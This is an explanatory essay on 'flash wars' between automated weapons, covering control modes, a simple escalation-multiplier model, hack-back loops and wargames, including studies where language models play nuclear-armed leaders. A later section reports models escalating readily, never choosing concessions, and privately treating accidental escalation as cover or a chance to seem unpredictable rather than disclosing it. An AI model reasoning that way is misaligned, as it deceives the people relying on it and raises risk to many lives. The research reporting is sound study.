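# Halting a Military Clash Between AI Systems: Why There Is No Neutral Referee, and How a Human Circuit Breaker Could Be Built

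## The problem: automated forces and nobody to call a timeout

Armed forces use automated systems to detect, track and attack targets, and some of these systems fire without a person approving the shot. Armed forces use them mainly because they work faster than people. When two hostile forces both rely on them, each side's systems may respond to the other's before any officer understands what started the exchange. Stock exchanges face a similar problem when automated trading programs drive prices out of control. An exchange can suspend trading while people find out what went wrong, but nobody has that power over the forces of two rival states.

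In a hypothetical case, two navies patrol the same strait during a dispute. Each has set its ships' air defences to automatic, because crews would have very little time to react to a missile coming over the horizon, and each keeps armed drones overhead that return fire automatically. One drone loses its radio link and drifts towards an opposing destroyer, whose computer classifies it as a missile and shoots it down. The other drones attack the destroyer, a second ship fires on the drones and the frigate that launched them, and the frigate's defences fire back. After perhaps two minutes, officers on both sides suspect a mistake and want a pause. But each captain can stop only their own ship from firing, which leaves its crew exposed to whatever the other navy still has in the air, and nobody above the two navies has the authority to order both to hold fire.

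The exchange in the strait is an escalation, an increase in the scale, intensity or scope of a conflict. It is also a flash war, because automated systems are acting and reacting faster than people can control. The term plays on the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices fell nearly 10 percent in minutes. The officers lack a circuit breaker, a rule or device that suspends activity when it crosses a preset limit so that people can assess and decide. American stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading automatically.

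### Who decides when a weapon fires

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision on each one. This is close to the Pentagon's 2012 definition, which Robillard quotes in *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us*. The Pentagon's definition expressly includes weapons that a person supervises and can override.

How much the watcher can do depends on the mode of control. Paul Scharre distinguished three modes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He had led the Pentagon working group behind the 2012 policy.

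With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each attack. Patriot, the US Army's defence against aircraft and missiles, works this way in its semi-autonomous mode, in which the software identifies and tracks targets and the crew authorises the launch. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can halt it. Aegis, which defends US warships, has such a mode for moments when several missiles may arrive at once from different directions. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in time. Scharre's example is the Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a single-use weapon that flies over a wide area searching for a target, in this case an enemy radar. The person who launches a Harpy chooses the region and the type of target but not the particular radar.

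None of this depends on how sophisticated the software is. A household thermostat is simple, yet as Scharre pointed out, it runs with the human out of the loop whenever the house is empty.

Automatic fire is often a setting, and crews can lose track of it. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew received a report of an incoming ballistic missile and brought the battery to "ready". The report was probably an artefact of electromagnetic interference. The operator either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in auto-fire mode. The battery fired at once, and the missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18C.

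In halting a clash, stopping time and damage potential matter more than the label on the control mode. Stopping time runs from the start of unwanted behaviour until a person's halt takes effect, including the delays in noticing the problem, understanding it and communicating by radio. Damage potential is the harm a failing system can do before a person can correct it. In Scharre's account, it grows with the stopping time, the rate of fire, the ammunition on board, the reach of the weapon and the kind of target. Suppose a launcher can fire every five seconds and its crew needs a minute to grasp that something is wrong and shut it down. It will have fired twelve missiles by then, even with a human on the loop throughout. Scharre compared this kind of supervision to giving an inattentive driver the steering wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed. He added that identical weapons carry identical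 software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them, and a military has to account for the damage potential of every copy in operation.

### Where the referee argument comes from

The idea of borrowing the circuit breaker from finance goes back at least to April 2015, when delegates to a United Nations weapons convention met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Two essays appeared that week on the news site Defense One, and both used the phrase "human circuit breaker". Alexander Velez-Green, then a research intern at CNAS, wrote Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, and two days later came Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, by Scharre and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. (The essays themselves carry no dates in some copies; CNAS lists them under 12 and 14 April in its bibliography for *The Ethical Autonomy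 Project*.)

The two essays use the phrase "human circuit breaker" rather differently. In Velez-Green's main scenario, Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's cyber defences trace the intrusion and automatically strike back, A's defences do the same, and the volume of attacks trips preset thresholds that widen the retaliation to new networks. The human circuit breaker is a person in the loop who can shut the operation down before it escalates out of control. But Velez-Green recognised that operators who see the spiral and cease fire leave their own networks open to the other side, and that no mechanism exists to enforce a halt on both. This is already most of the argument about a referee, although Velez-Green doesn't frame it that way.

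Scharre and Horowitz considered a single country whose autonomous weapon malfunctions or is hacked. The weapon could keep engaging targets until it ran out of ammunition, and the human circuit breaker is the person who halts it. They warned that a software "kill switch" helps only while the communications link holds and the weapon still responds to commands.

Neither essay strictly defines the phrase. A usable definition is a person with the authority, information, time and technical means to halt automated military action. A captain in the strait has authority over one ship and probably has the technical means, but it is much less clear whether the captain has the information or the time.

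Scharre joined the two lines of thought in the CNAS report of February 2016. He argued that rivals do not show each other their algorithms, so neither side can foresee how their automated systems will interact. A military cannot solve this by making its own system predictable, because an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. If the systems also act faster than people react, they can do a great deal of harm before anyone intervenes. Financial markets have the same features, but outside regulators can impose circuit breakers on them. In war, Scharre wrote, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", and he concluded that militaries would have to set up their own fail-safe measures.

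The premise looks right, but the conclusion doesn't cover everything the premise does. A fail-safe on one's own weapons is a good remedy for the danger that takes up most of Scharre's report, a malfunctioning weapon that kills friendly troops or civilians until somebody switches it off. In the strait, however, only the first shot was an error, and every system then did what its crew had set it to do. A fail-safe in one navy would stop only that navy's fire, and the officers who used it would be trusting the other navy to stop as well. Even excellent stop controls would therefore let a military deal with its own malfunctions without giving it a way to end the fight.

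Scharre repeated the point almost ten years later in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. CNAS posted the interview on 17 December 2025 as *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War*. He said that markets can take trading offline, but war has no way to call a timeout, and that "we don't have good answers" on how to end a war that runs at superhuman speed. He also said the full version of the problem is several decades away, when each side would have thousands of cooperating drones and commanders would be reduced to something like coaches on the sideline.

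### What is in the field by December 2026

The oldest part of the strait scenario is air and missile defence with automatic modes, which countries have had since at least the 1980s. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with human-supervised defences of this kind. Scharre said in the interview, however, that militaries have seldom used the automatic modes in actual conflicts.

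Automation has moved fastest in Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister, said drones carry out about 95 percent of battlefield strikes, as Thomas (2026) reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. That figure doesn't measure automation, because it includes many drones that a person flies by remote control. According to Mother Jones, many drones in the war now have terminal guidance, software that takes control for the last 500 metres of flight. A pilot picks the target, and the software holds on to it when jamming cuts the radio link.

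Autonomous guidance improves accuracy so much that nobody is likely to give it up. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, published in April 2026, described a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, that drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. CSIS found that autonomous guidance raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so one or two drones can often do the work of eight or nine. One company mass-produces a guidance module for $50 to $100. Even so, CSIS found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that locates, selects and attacks targets entirely by itself.

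That finding may already be out of date. In May 2026, Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* cited experts who had spoken to the BBC about the Hornet, a Ukrainian loitering munition. Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes said that Ukraine can send hundreds of them more than 100 miles toward a general area, where AI steers each one onto whatever Russian military target it comes across. His description leaves open whether a person approves the final attack. If nobody does, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon by any ordinary definition. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, published by the Ukrainian news agency UNN in September 2026, an expert said it was too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons because an operator still guides the drone to the area. But the same expert described a drone that loses contact and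 then searches for and identifies the target independently. People in the field seem to disagree more about the term "fully autonomous" than about what the drones do.

Elsewhere, the clearest change is in the software behind the weapons. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that the Pentagon was using AI-powered weapons in the US-Israeli war against Iran, along with tools such as Anthropic's AI model Claude. It also reported that the Israeli military had used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. A program that detects targets is not an autonomous weapon if a person decides on each strike. The Pentagon has also delivered thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the Iran war, according to its release *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (Newsroom America, 2026). The release does not specify how many of them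 can choose a target.

The separate parts of the strait scenario exist. There are ship defences that fire by themselves and drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. But large networked swarms on both sides, reacting to each other, are still only planned.

### What is planned

The United States has the most ambitious plan. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters meant to expand autonomous and robotic systems across the whole military, as Military Times reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027, about 240 times the 2026 figure of $226 million, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026).

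The command itself does not exist yet. A Pentagon memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, calls for a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and a first operating capability by 1 October 2027. Accounts differ on how much Congress has to do. Vincent wrote that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a legal analysis in The National Law Review, held that the president can create one under existing law and then notify Congress, but that the Senate must confirm the commander and the special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. For now, the Pentagon has a smaller office for unmanned systems, which it set up in the summer of 2026 to oversee its scattered drone programmes.

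Other projects are at a similar stage. The Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal 2028. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes Swarm Forge, a programme to test tactics for fighting with and against drone swarms, and Agent Network, a programme to develop AI agents for battle management.

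According to the memo Vincent quoted, the new command's approved mission is about building unmanned systems quickly, keeping them affordable and "winning the cost exchange". Those are sensible aims for an organisation that buys drones, but they do not include halting the drones, which nobody will do unless somebody else takes on the job.

### Who could stop a clash

To stop a clash like the one in the strait scenario, an outsider would need standing with both governments, a view of what was happening, and a way to make two navies obey within minutes. Scharre took it as obvious that no such party exists. It would still be useful to identify which of these things a financial exchange has and a mediator lacks, because a partial substitute might supply some of them.

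Without anyone else's agreement, one side can also limit where its weapons may go, how long they may run and what they may shoot at, and it can put a person in a position to halt them. The value of these measures depends on whether that person can act within the stopping time and on what happens to the force that stops first.

Before a crisis, rivals may also be able to agree on a procedure for a shared pause, in which both forces halt at the same time. A more modest option is a confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or a notice of exercises, which lowers the risk of misjudgment without limiting arms. Scharre's report includes a warning about relying on hotlines. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported five incoming American missiles, and Moscow could have used its hotline to ask Washington whether the attack was real. An American denial would have been worth very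 little, since a country that had launched its missiles would have denied it too.

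## How automated systems can drive each other to escalate

In spring 2011, biologist Michael Eisen's lab wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook on how fruit flies develop. Eisen (2011) reported in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, while the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. The other new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, and both prices were climbing.

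The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) explained that both sellers had left their prices to software. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's. A few hours later, the other set its price at 1.27059 times the new one. Neither rule is strange, since the first undercuts a competitor by a fraction of a percent and the second could suit a seller whose many good ratings let it charge more. But together they multiplied both prices by about 1.268 every day. Ten rounds took the more expensive copy from $2.2 million to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, and the second program lowered its price to $134.97.

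Velez-Green opened the Defense One essay on killer robots with this price war, and it is a better guide to a flash war than it may seem. Both programs followed their rules exactly, and one of the rules even lowered the price slightly each time. As Eisen pointed out, the spiral needed only two factors whose product was greater than 1. It didn't need much speed either, since each round took a day, and the sellers still let it run for at least ten days.

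### A simple model of an exchange of fire

The same arithmetic works for weapons. Suppose side A answers any attack with *a* times the force it received, and side B answers with *b* times. If A opens with an amount *F*, B sends back *bF*, and A then sends *abF*. Each full round multiplies the exchange by *ab*, so after *n* rounds A is firing

*F* × (*ab*)ⁿ

The exchange grows if *ab* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The number of rounds before a halt is the stopping time divided by the length of a round.

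An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. In the strait scenario, the officers needed about two minutes just to suspect a mistake, so it is optimistic to assume they could stop the exchange in two minutes. If each round takes ten seconds, 12 rounds fit in that time. If each side answers with 1.3 times what it received, which a commander might consider firm but measured, each round multiplies the fire by 1.69, and after 12 rounds it has grown about 540 times. If each side answers with 0.9 times what it received, the fire shrinks to about 8 percent of its opening level in the same two minutes without anyone intervening. Even if that exchange never stopped, side A would fire only about five times its opening salvo in total.

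These two exchanges are equally fast, so speed alone does not produce a flash war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that a single error could start one if several nations automate their defences. That follows only if the responses are strong enough to amplify each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) is more careful, noting that a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as part of its input, can either amplify behaviour or dampen it.

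Faster rounds make a growing exchange grow faster and a shrinking one fade sooner. With rounds of five seconds instead of ten, the growing exchange would reach nearly 300,000 times its opening level. With ten-second rounds, halving the stopping time to one minute would reduce the growth from 540 times to about 23. Lowering both multipliers from 1.3 to 1.1 instead would reduce it to about 10, without anyone having to react faster. A military worried about flash wars should therefore care about how strongly its systems retaliate at least as much as about how quickly its officers can reach the switch.

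Because growth depends only on the product of the two sides' response ratios, one side can stop it alone. If A answers with 1.3 times what it receives, B can make the exchange shrink by answering with less than 77 percent of what it receives. Slight restraint is not enough. The bookseller who undercut the competition by 0.17 percent would have had to undercut it by more than 21 percent to bring prices down. In a fight, B would have to return less fire than it took in every round, which few commanders would accept.

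Lewis Richardson, who studied the causes of the two world wars, described arms races with a similar model. In his equations, each country adds weapons in proportion to its rival's arsenal and cuts back in proportion to the burden of its own. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) restates his condition that, for a stable balance, the product of the two countries' restraint coefficients must exceed the product of their fear coefficients. Here too, the outcome depends on both countries.

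Faria and Martynyuk then add a delay before the countries respond. In their model, slow responses are destabilising, which seems to contradict the worry about speed. Past a critical delay, two countries that would otherwise have settled into a balance keep overshooting it in ever larger swings. For two identical countries, the critical delay is π/2 divided by the sum of the fear and restraint coefficients. If those were 0.3 and 0.5 per year, the critical delay would be about two years.

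The model deals with arsenals that grow over years, so it isn't direct evidence about exchanges of fire. But the contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the harm in these equations comes from late restraint. If each country reacted late only to its rival and trimmed its own arsenal without delay, the balance would hold however late those reactions were. In the strait, restraint is late because the machines react at once while the people who might hold them back take longer.

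### What the model leaves out

Ammunition is the most obvious omission. If side A opened with two missiles, 540-fold growth would mean firing more than a thousand in the final round, far more than any warship carries. A ship with 100 missiles would run out about a minute into the fight. That limits the damage, but the ship would run out a minute before any order to halt took effect. The fight could also continue if other ships joined in.

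A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about three kilometres in ten seconds, so ten-second rounds are realistic only when the two forces are very close together or when each side's systems respond to a launch without waiting for the missile to arrive. If they do wait, rounds get longer as the range increases, and fewer of them fit into the stopping time.

The model also leaves out deliberate restraint. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre observed that a government can give people ambiguous guidance, such as permission to defend themselves as long as they don't start a war. A captain may not know exactly what that means but can make a reasonable attempt to follow it, for instance by letting one provocation pass. Software's designers have to specify its replies beforehand, so they can write in restraint only for situations they have thought of.

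Finally, the model treats force as a single quantity, but governments care a great deal about what the force hits, so two exchanges with the same multiplier could end very differently. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation. Escalation is accidental when a state does something it never meant to do, perhaps because of a malfunction, and inadvertent when the state means to act but does not know that the act crosses its opponent's red line. The destroyer's shot at the drifting drone was accidental. The later fire on the frigate could be inadvertent, because the other navy would probably see an attack on sailors differently from the loss of a drone.

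So the model poorly predicts how large a real clash would become, and it can't show whether such spirals happen. It is more useful for comparing remedies.

### Damage potential and tight coupling

Scharre illustrated damage potential with two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew has to launch it at a known or likely target. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both weapons mistake civilian equipment for an enemy radar, their crews could stop launching more of them. But they might be unable to recall any Harpies already in the air, which could have hours left to hit the wrong targets. A drone that carried several missiles would have even greater damage potential, even with identical targeting software.

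A single faulty weapon does damage roughly in proportion to time, but when two systems escalate in response to each other, their rate of fire climbs, and they do far more damage in the last few seconds than in the first few. In the example with multipliers of 1.3, side A fires about two fifths of its total in the final round. A halt ten seconds earlier would have prevented that entire round.

Time is short in such an exchange partly because the two forces are tightly coupled, meaning that there is no slack between them and what happens in one directly affects the other. The term comes from Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), applies the idea to autonomous weapons and lists "flash war" among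 the possible causes of failure.

Perrow's best-known case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In Scharre's retelling, the first faults and the automatic safety responses to them took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open. Some of their instruments were wrong. UNIDIR adds that the operators did not believe certain readings because these didn't fit their idea of how the plant could behave.

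Two navies with their defences on automatic form a tightly coupled system of this sort, even though nobody designed it as one. In one respect it is harder to understand than the power plant, because half of the relevant instruments in the strait are aboard the other navy's ships. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators all worked for the same plant and wanted the same outcome.

### Why rivals cannot test their systems against each other

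Engineers normally find bad interactions by testing, but they miss some even with friendly systems. Scharre described how eight American F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. The crossing was foreseeable, but nobody had tested how the software would handle it.

Software that learns from data is harder to check. UNIDIR wrote in 2016 that engineers could observe such a system in many scenarios but could not formally prove how it would behave. It cited Google's self-driving cars, which had by then driven more than two million kilometres on real roads and, according to the company, still needed considerably more testing. It is hard to see how weapons meant to fight an enemy could be tested under comparably real conditions.

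Methods of proof may improve, but they would solve only half of the problem. A navy that knew everything about its own software would know *a*, but whether the exchange grows depends on *ab*, and *b* depends on a rival's classified code, which the rival can change with an update the night before a clash. Scharre said in the 80,000 Hours interview that countries assessing the balance of power can count each other's ships and aircraft, but have no good way to find out whose swarming algorithm is better short of fighting.

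Peter Eckersley, then at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the interactions between opposing nations' systems "impossible to model" in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018). That seems a bit too strong. A military can run its software against simulated opponents, some milder and some harsher, to see whether its own rules overreact. If it thought the rival's multiplier might be as high as 1.5, it would know that it had to keep its own below about 0.67. But the simulated opponents would be based on its own guesses, so the tests could miss behavior it hadn't anticipated.

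### How much time each kind of fighting allows

Automation doesn't speed up everything equally, because missiles and tanks still take time to travel. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre gave rough durations for several kinds of conflict. The table compares these with a stopping time of two minutes. The figures for close-in defence and all the round counts are illustrative.

| Kind of fighting | How fast it unfolds | Rounds within two minutes |
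|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Seconds to minutes | From one or two to more than 100 |
| Close-in missile defence | Seconds | 4 to 12, if a round takes 10 to 30 seconds |
| Missile exchanges | About 20 minutes for a flight, several hours for the whole exchange | Less than one |
| Ground offensives | Days at the very least, often weeks | None |

A ship's crew has little time to react to a low-flying missile because the curve of the Earth hides it until it is close. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying five metres above the waves at a distance of about 28 kilometres. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in roughly a minute and a half, and one flying at two and a half times the speed of sound covers it in about half a minute. A crew that spends 20 seconds discussing whether the faster missile is real has used most of the time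 available to shoot it down.

Long-range missile exchanges look much more manageable, since 20 minutes is enough for a telephone call, but most missiles cannot be called back, so the stopping time includes the flight of everything already in the air. An order to cease fire would reach the launchers within minutes, but explosions would continue for perhaps another quarter of an hour, and the other side would have to believe that no more missiles were coming. Scharre also expects future salvos to contain thousands of drones and missiles, which would force defenders to automate. An exchange lasting several hours could then contain hundreds of close-in fights lasting seconds each.

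Ground offensives give political leaders time to meet, argue and change their minds, so it is hard to imagine one becoming a flash war in the strict sense, though an individual skirmish between drones could still escalate out of control.

Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation, used well, could also give leaders longer to decide in a nuclear crisis by processing warnings faster. A computer that sorts radar tracks in two seconds instead of two minutes saves its commander almost two minutes. The commander can use that time to think only if the military doesn't use it to shoot sooner.

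### When two networks hack back

Cyber operations have the shortest rounds, and Scharre expects people to lose direct control there well before they do elsewhere. Networks are software's native environment, and he compared the tempo to that of financial trading. He said some Russian cyberattacks have taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure within seconds. When rounds are this short, even a slight overreaction compounds quickly. If each round took one second and made the exchange 5 percent larger, the exchange would grow about 350 times in two minutes.

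Velez-Green's scenario in Defense One, in which two countries automatically hack back, shows how such a loop could start. Country A hacks Country B to spy on it, which governments resent but usually tolerate. B's automatic counterattack may be the most important step, because it answers theft with damage. A's defences register the counterattack as an attack rather than a reply to A's own spying, and they answer it in the same way.

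The tracing can also go wrong. Velez-Green called hacking back technically feasible but extremely challenging, and spies commonly route their intrusions through other people's machines, so B's counterattack could hit a hospital or a company in a third country. If that country also had automatic defences, they would join the loop.

Velez-Green also described how the exchange could spread without preset thresholds that widen the retaliation. Attacks knock out the computers doing the fighting, and others come online to take over.

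The thresholds are more treacherous because they make the multiplier depend on the size of the exchange. Suppose both countries' systems respond to an attack at 0.9 times its size below a threshold and 1.3 times above it. Every small intrusion would fizzle out. This could go on for years, and the operators could reasonably conclude that their defences were stable. The first intrusion above the threshold would set off a spiral that none of that experience had prepared them for.

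Ammunition limits this kind of fight less than it limits a fight at sea, because an attacker can repeat a working attack at almost no cost, at least until the defender repairs the flaw it exploits.

It isn't clear how close any country is to building such defences. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that hacking back was not American policy and was not expected to become so, though governments and companies were investing in "active" defences that could include it. If two rivals did build them, the most serious consequences might come after the automated exchange had ended. Russia has already used cyberattacks to shut down parts of Ukraine's power grid, as Scharre noted in the 80,000 Hours interview. A government facing a blackout could not undo the two minutes of cyberattacks that caused it, but it would still have hours to decide whether to respond with missiles.

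## What wargames, simulations and real crises show

No flash war has happened yet, so the evidence for the danger covers its stages separately. In the strait scenario, the destroyer's shot at a harmless drone was an unwanted engagement, and the firing that followed was a local exchange. It would have become a wider war only if the two governments had kept fighting. Unwanted engagements do happen, as when a Patriot battery killed an American pilot by friendly fire in 2003. Local exchanges between machines, and their growth into wars, are much harder to study, so researchers mostly rely on wargames, in which people or, more recently, AI models play out an invented crisis.

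### A wargame with autonomous forces

The wargame that comes closest to weapons reacting to each other appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues for RAND, a US research organisation. The players had autonomous systems with different autonomy settings to choose from. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation.

Players also used the settings to signal resolve and commitment. If a navy switches its air defences to automatic, its rival knows that they will fire on any missile, however nervous the captains are. But the switch also removes the captains' chance to notice a mistake before the defences fire. A crisis could therefore push both sides towards automatic fire even when neither needs the extra speed.

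RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially those meant to de-escalate. An officer who sees an opposing destroyer turn away may guess what its captain means by it, while software may register only a change of course.

This was one exploratory game, and the designers of any wargame have to decide how its machines behave. The game is good evidence that people can lose control of a conflict in roughly the way the theory predicts, but it can't show how often they would. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes two more games, run for RAND with autonomous combat vehicles. Those games focused on how well the vehicles would fight, so their results don't help much here.

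CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a larger set of games, in which AI had less effect. Researchers ran these crisis simulations in early 2023 as a randomised trial, using players with at least ten years of national security experience, and varied how much the players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. The balance of AI capabilities didn't seem to change how risky the players thought escalation was. This is compatible with RAND's result, because CSIS tested the effect of people's beliefs about a rival's machines, while RAND let the machines act. If both results hold, commanders may not become more careful when they face an automated opponent, even though they should.

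### Language models as heads of state

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can play hundreds of games, while experienced officials are expensive and can play only a few. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, an early study that much of the later work cites, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) told models to act as the military or foreign-policy decision-makers of invented countries, while another model generated the consequences. The available actions ranged from messages and trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes.

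All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed statistically significant escalation early in the game, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Some of the escalation was sudden and hard to predict. But peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models produced some. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts this design to study legal and moral harms, so it isn't a replication of the escalation result.

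In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which made headlines, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models met in six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

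At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), and 76 percent of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The one game without tactical nuclear use must have been GPT-5.2's game against itself, because neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in its 40 turns. The table gives each model's record over its 14 appearances, counting a game against a copy of itself as two appearances.

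| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic threats | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in any game, not even a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but when one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be as little as a threat, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

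GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it faced a deadline. It would have looked safe if tested only in open-ended games, where it was so restrained that it won none of its games against other models. When the scenario set a time limit, it won 75 percent of its games, and its median peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175, the level for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, just short of a final warning before a strategic strike.

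### How much the rules of the game explain

The 95 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because it counts games rather than decisions. The average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two players together made about 32 choices. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of such games would include at least one. The rate in Payne's games was higher, but even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or something worse in at most 11 percent of its actions, as a critic pointed out on the forum LessWrong in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*.

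The scoring also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat against the enemy's cities earned no more territory than a much milder nuclear threat. This gave players a reason to use one, because their biggest threats would then earn more. The models weren't shown the point values, but they were shown how the balance changed after each turn.

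Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, the prompt included the line "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". But this can't be the whole explanation, because nuclear weapons were also in play in eight of the nine games without a deadline, where the prompts mostly contained warnings about looking weak.

The LessWrong critic's main complaint was about accidents. Once a player's action reached the level of nuclear signalling, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would make it one to three steps more severe, and accidents never made an action milder. They happened 46 times and produced two of the three cases of strategic nuclear war. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Payne reported this, but elsewhere in the paper he described GPT-5.2 as willing to escalate to strategic nuclear war, which the critic rightly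 says overstates what the model did.

The models' behavior after an accident is more relevant to a flash war. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, and it could have said so in its public statement. Several times, the models' private reasoning instead treated the accident as an opportunity. In Claude's reasoning, an unintended escalation could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. In GPT-5.2's, it was a chance to look unpredictable. A human government might also be tempted to exploit an accident, which in the strait would mean keeping quiet about the malfunction that started the clash.

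Two studies from August 2026 tested GPT-5.2 in very different settings. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about crises involving real countries, with no opponent and no score. Every model, including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers about escalation and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), a model advised the only nuclear power in a two-country game, where launching won at once with no risk of retaliation. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the scenario and the language.

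So the same model used nuclear weapons almost never, in 9 of 14 appearances, or almost always. The units differ, but it would be hard to call any of these numbers the model's tendency to use nuclear weapons. Much smaller changes also affect what models choose. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese instead of English, without changing the rest of the English prompt, launches fell from 93 to 37 percent in a scenario where the model's side was already winning. Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, shuffling the order of the options. The models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of prompts, and for 24 percent they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

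*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers a plausible reason why models escalate so readily when a game allows it. Models learn from what people have published about nuclear strategy, and much of that is about threats and resolve, with far less about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. The explanation is hard to test because AI companies don't publish their training data.

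### What a model playing a president can't show

None of these language-model studies tests speed. Turns in Payne's game have no fixed length, and deadlines are counted in turns rather than seconds. The two sides also move simultaneously, so a model has to guess what its opponent is about to do. In the strait, by contrast, the destroyer's computer reacts to a drone already on its radar, using rules that engineers wrote years earlier and that don't take account of reputation or alliances. A chatbot's threats against cities when it plays a president are therefore very weak evidence about whether two air defence systems would set each other off.

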